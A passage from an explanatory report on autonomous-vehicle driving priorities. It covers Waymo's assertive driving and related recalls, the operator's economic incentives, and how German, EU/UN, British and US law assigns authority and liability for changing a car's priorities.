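Ludwick's example, with a stopped delivery truck and a double yellow line, closely matches the obstacle scene at the start of the report. Waymo's cars now cross the line, as a human driver would. Ludwick points out that drivers also have a duty not to obstruct traffic, so the two rules conflict and the company has to decide which takes priority. As with the road clips discussed earlier, the manoeuvre doesn't show how the software makes that choice.

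Waymo reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers. If the comparison is sound, this is good evidence about the fleet's overall record, but it does not compare the cars before and after they became more assertive. Near misses with pedestrians could also increase without changing the figure for serious crashes.

Regulators have since found several problems with Waymo's driving:

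- School buses: in Austin the school district recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, but most of the incidents happened after the date by which it said it had fixed the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix worked, as Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.
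- Closed freeway lanes: California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after cars entered active construction zones. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* quotes the state's Department of Motor Vehicles calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country and issued a recall, for which it was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It reported no collisions from these events.
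- Police directing traffic: a second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and then lost sight of the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles recalled at 4,488, the company's whole driverless fleet.

None of these sources links the problems to the assertiveness change. A car could drive into a construction zone because it failed to recognise the closure, whatever its priorities. The school-bus cases seem more likely to involve how the car decides when to wait and when to go, but that is a guess until NHTSA identifies their causes.

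### What the operator gains from a shorter trip

A robotaxi operator has a financial reason to prefer assertive driving, because a car that finishes each trip sooner can carry more passengers. Passengers also benefit by arriving sooner, while pedestrians at crosswalks bear some of the added risk without receiving either benefit.

Suppose an update saves one minute per trip, the car earns 50 cents a minute, and the update adds a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a pedestrian on each trip. Using the $11.6 million value of a statistical life from earlier, the added risk costs $1.16 per trip. If the passenger values her minute at 30 cents, the total benefit is 80 cents, so the update does more harm than good. But the operator gains 50 cents, so it still profits if it expects to pay less than 43% of the cost of the deaths. If the added risk were one in 100 million, it would cost about 12 cents,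 and the update would be worthwhile overall.

The result depends on the size of the risk, which the operator can measure best but has little reason to publish. Making a robotaxi more assertive may also prevent some crashes, because a hesitant one can block an ambulance or provoke the driver behind it into a dangerous overtake. Operators also have reasons beyond lawsuits to avoid bad driving, since the freeway ban probably cost Waymo far more than any single fine.

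### Germany: the order at the top is law

Germany comes closest to putting a ranking into law. Its Road Traffic Act has covered autonomous vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021. Under section 1e, the car's accident-avoidance system must be designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable and the system can only affect what is harmed, it must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If several people's lives are at risk, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. These provisions closely follow the Ethics Commission's rules, but unlike those rules, they are binding.

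The act also covers the blocked lane. If a car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must first enter a minimal-risk state, usually by stopping safely. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a technical supervisor, a person who monitors the vehicle remotely and can approve the proposal. Even with approval, the car must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people. Human safety therefore comes before the supervisor's instruction, whereas CoPhy put the user's command first. A car that crosses a solid line on its own initiative, as Waymo's do, would not fit this procedure.

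A passenger or operator can't lawfully have a setting that puts property above life. A manufacturer can change how the system works within the statutory limits, but it needs an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority and would have to show that the changed system still qualifies. After a crash, the vehicle's keeper is liable regardless of fault. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect, and the supervisor for negligence.

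The act does not specify whether the car should prioritize its passengers or people outside it, or whether it should save two people instead of one. It also leaves open the order of clearance, lane keeping and comfort, except where traffic rules determine it.

### European and UN rules

The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles fills one of these gaps. It repeats the ban on weighing personal characteristics and also bars the car from putting its occupants' lives ahead of the lives of people outside it. The egoist end of the Ethical Knob would therefore be unlawful in a car approved under this regulation. The wording doesn't rule out a car that protects outsiders first, so a control that passengers could turn only towards altruism might be allowed if an approval authority accepted it.

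The EU, the UK, Japan and others apply UN regulations to changes made after approval. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must check whether it affects anything that the authority approved, and if it does, the authority has to approve the change. Changing a priority therefore needs approval only if it affects an approved characteristic. An update that reduced the room left for cyclists may need approval, depending on what the approval documents specify about clearance.

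UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, keeps the driver responsible and requires the system to check that the driver is paying attention. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the system to obey local traffic rules while it is driving. UN members had scheduled a June 2026 vote on a broader regulation for automated driving, but under the usual procedure that regulation could not take effect before early 2027.

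Liability mostly depends on national law. Under an EU directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and manufacturers can be liable for defects caused by their own updates. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can also be treated as its manufacturer. This could apply to a fleet operator that rewrote a car's priorities.

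### Great Britain: careful and competent

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't rank harms. It requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles aimed at making automated cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer overall. To be authorised, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, so it allows something like a tolerance where the German act requires the car to stop and ask.

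Each authorised car has a company responsible for how it drives, usually the manufacturer or software developer. That company could change a priority if the car still met the conditions of its authorisation. If the car does not meet them, ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A licensed operator must oversee any car that has no responsible person on board. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

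Under a 2018 act, the insurer bears civil liability first and can then claim from whoever was at fault. The act also lets the insurer refuse to cover an owner's own injuries if she altered the software in a way her policy prohibits. A pedestrian she hit could still claim, and the insurer could try to recover the money from the owner. Neither act specifies whether choosing a setting from the manufacturer's own menu counts as altering the software. In its most recent timetable, the government planned to bring the full authorisation system into force in the second half of 2027.

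### The United States: change first, recall later

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety standard specifies how driving software should rank safety, traffic rules and progress. Tesla could therefore introduce Mad Max without federal approval, and drivers can select it without permission. NHTSA can intervene afterwards if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, as the rolling-stop recall shows.

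States regulate driving and licensing. In California, a company needs state permits to run driverless cars, and the Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict them, as it did on the freeways. When police stopped the Waymo in San Bruno, they could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, a state law has let officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The notice records the violation, but ordinary negligence and product liability law still determine who pays for a crash.

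The driver's full responsibility under driver assistance doesn't rule out manufacturer liability. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, even though the driver had been looking for his phone. Tesla said it would appeal.

### Who may change what

| Rules | User or operator | Manufacturer | Liable after a crash |
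|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, autonomous vehicles | Can't put property above life; a supervisor may approve a single manoeuvre | May change the system within the statutory limits, with a federal permit | Keeper first, then possibly manufacturer or supervisor |
| EU, fully automated vehicles | Can't put passengers' lives above those of people outside | Needs approval for changes to approved characteristics | Depends on national law; manufacturer for defects |
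| Great Britain, authorised vehicles | No express right to change priorities; prohibited alterations can reduce the owner's cover | May change them if the car still meets its authorisation | Insurer first, which can then claim from others |
| US, driver assistance | May choose any setting the manufacturer offers | No prior federal approval; recall possible | Driver, and possibly manufacturer |
| California, driverless vehicles | Operator must keep to its permits | State permit; no federal approval of priorities | Courts decide; traffic notices go to the manufacturer |

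None of these laws gives passengers a right to reorder a car's priorities or expressly forbids every setting that would let them do so. They also leave open whether the plea of necessity that Contissa and colleagues discussed would cover a choice made before the trip. The clearest prohibitions concern choices between lives in unavoidable crashes, which are very rare. For everyday driving choices, such as how closely to pass a cyclist or when to move off after a pedestrian has crossed, the law mostly sets minimum distances and general duties of care, and the manufacturer decides the rest.
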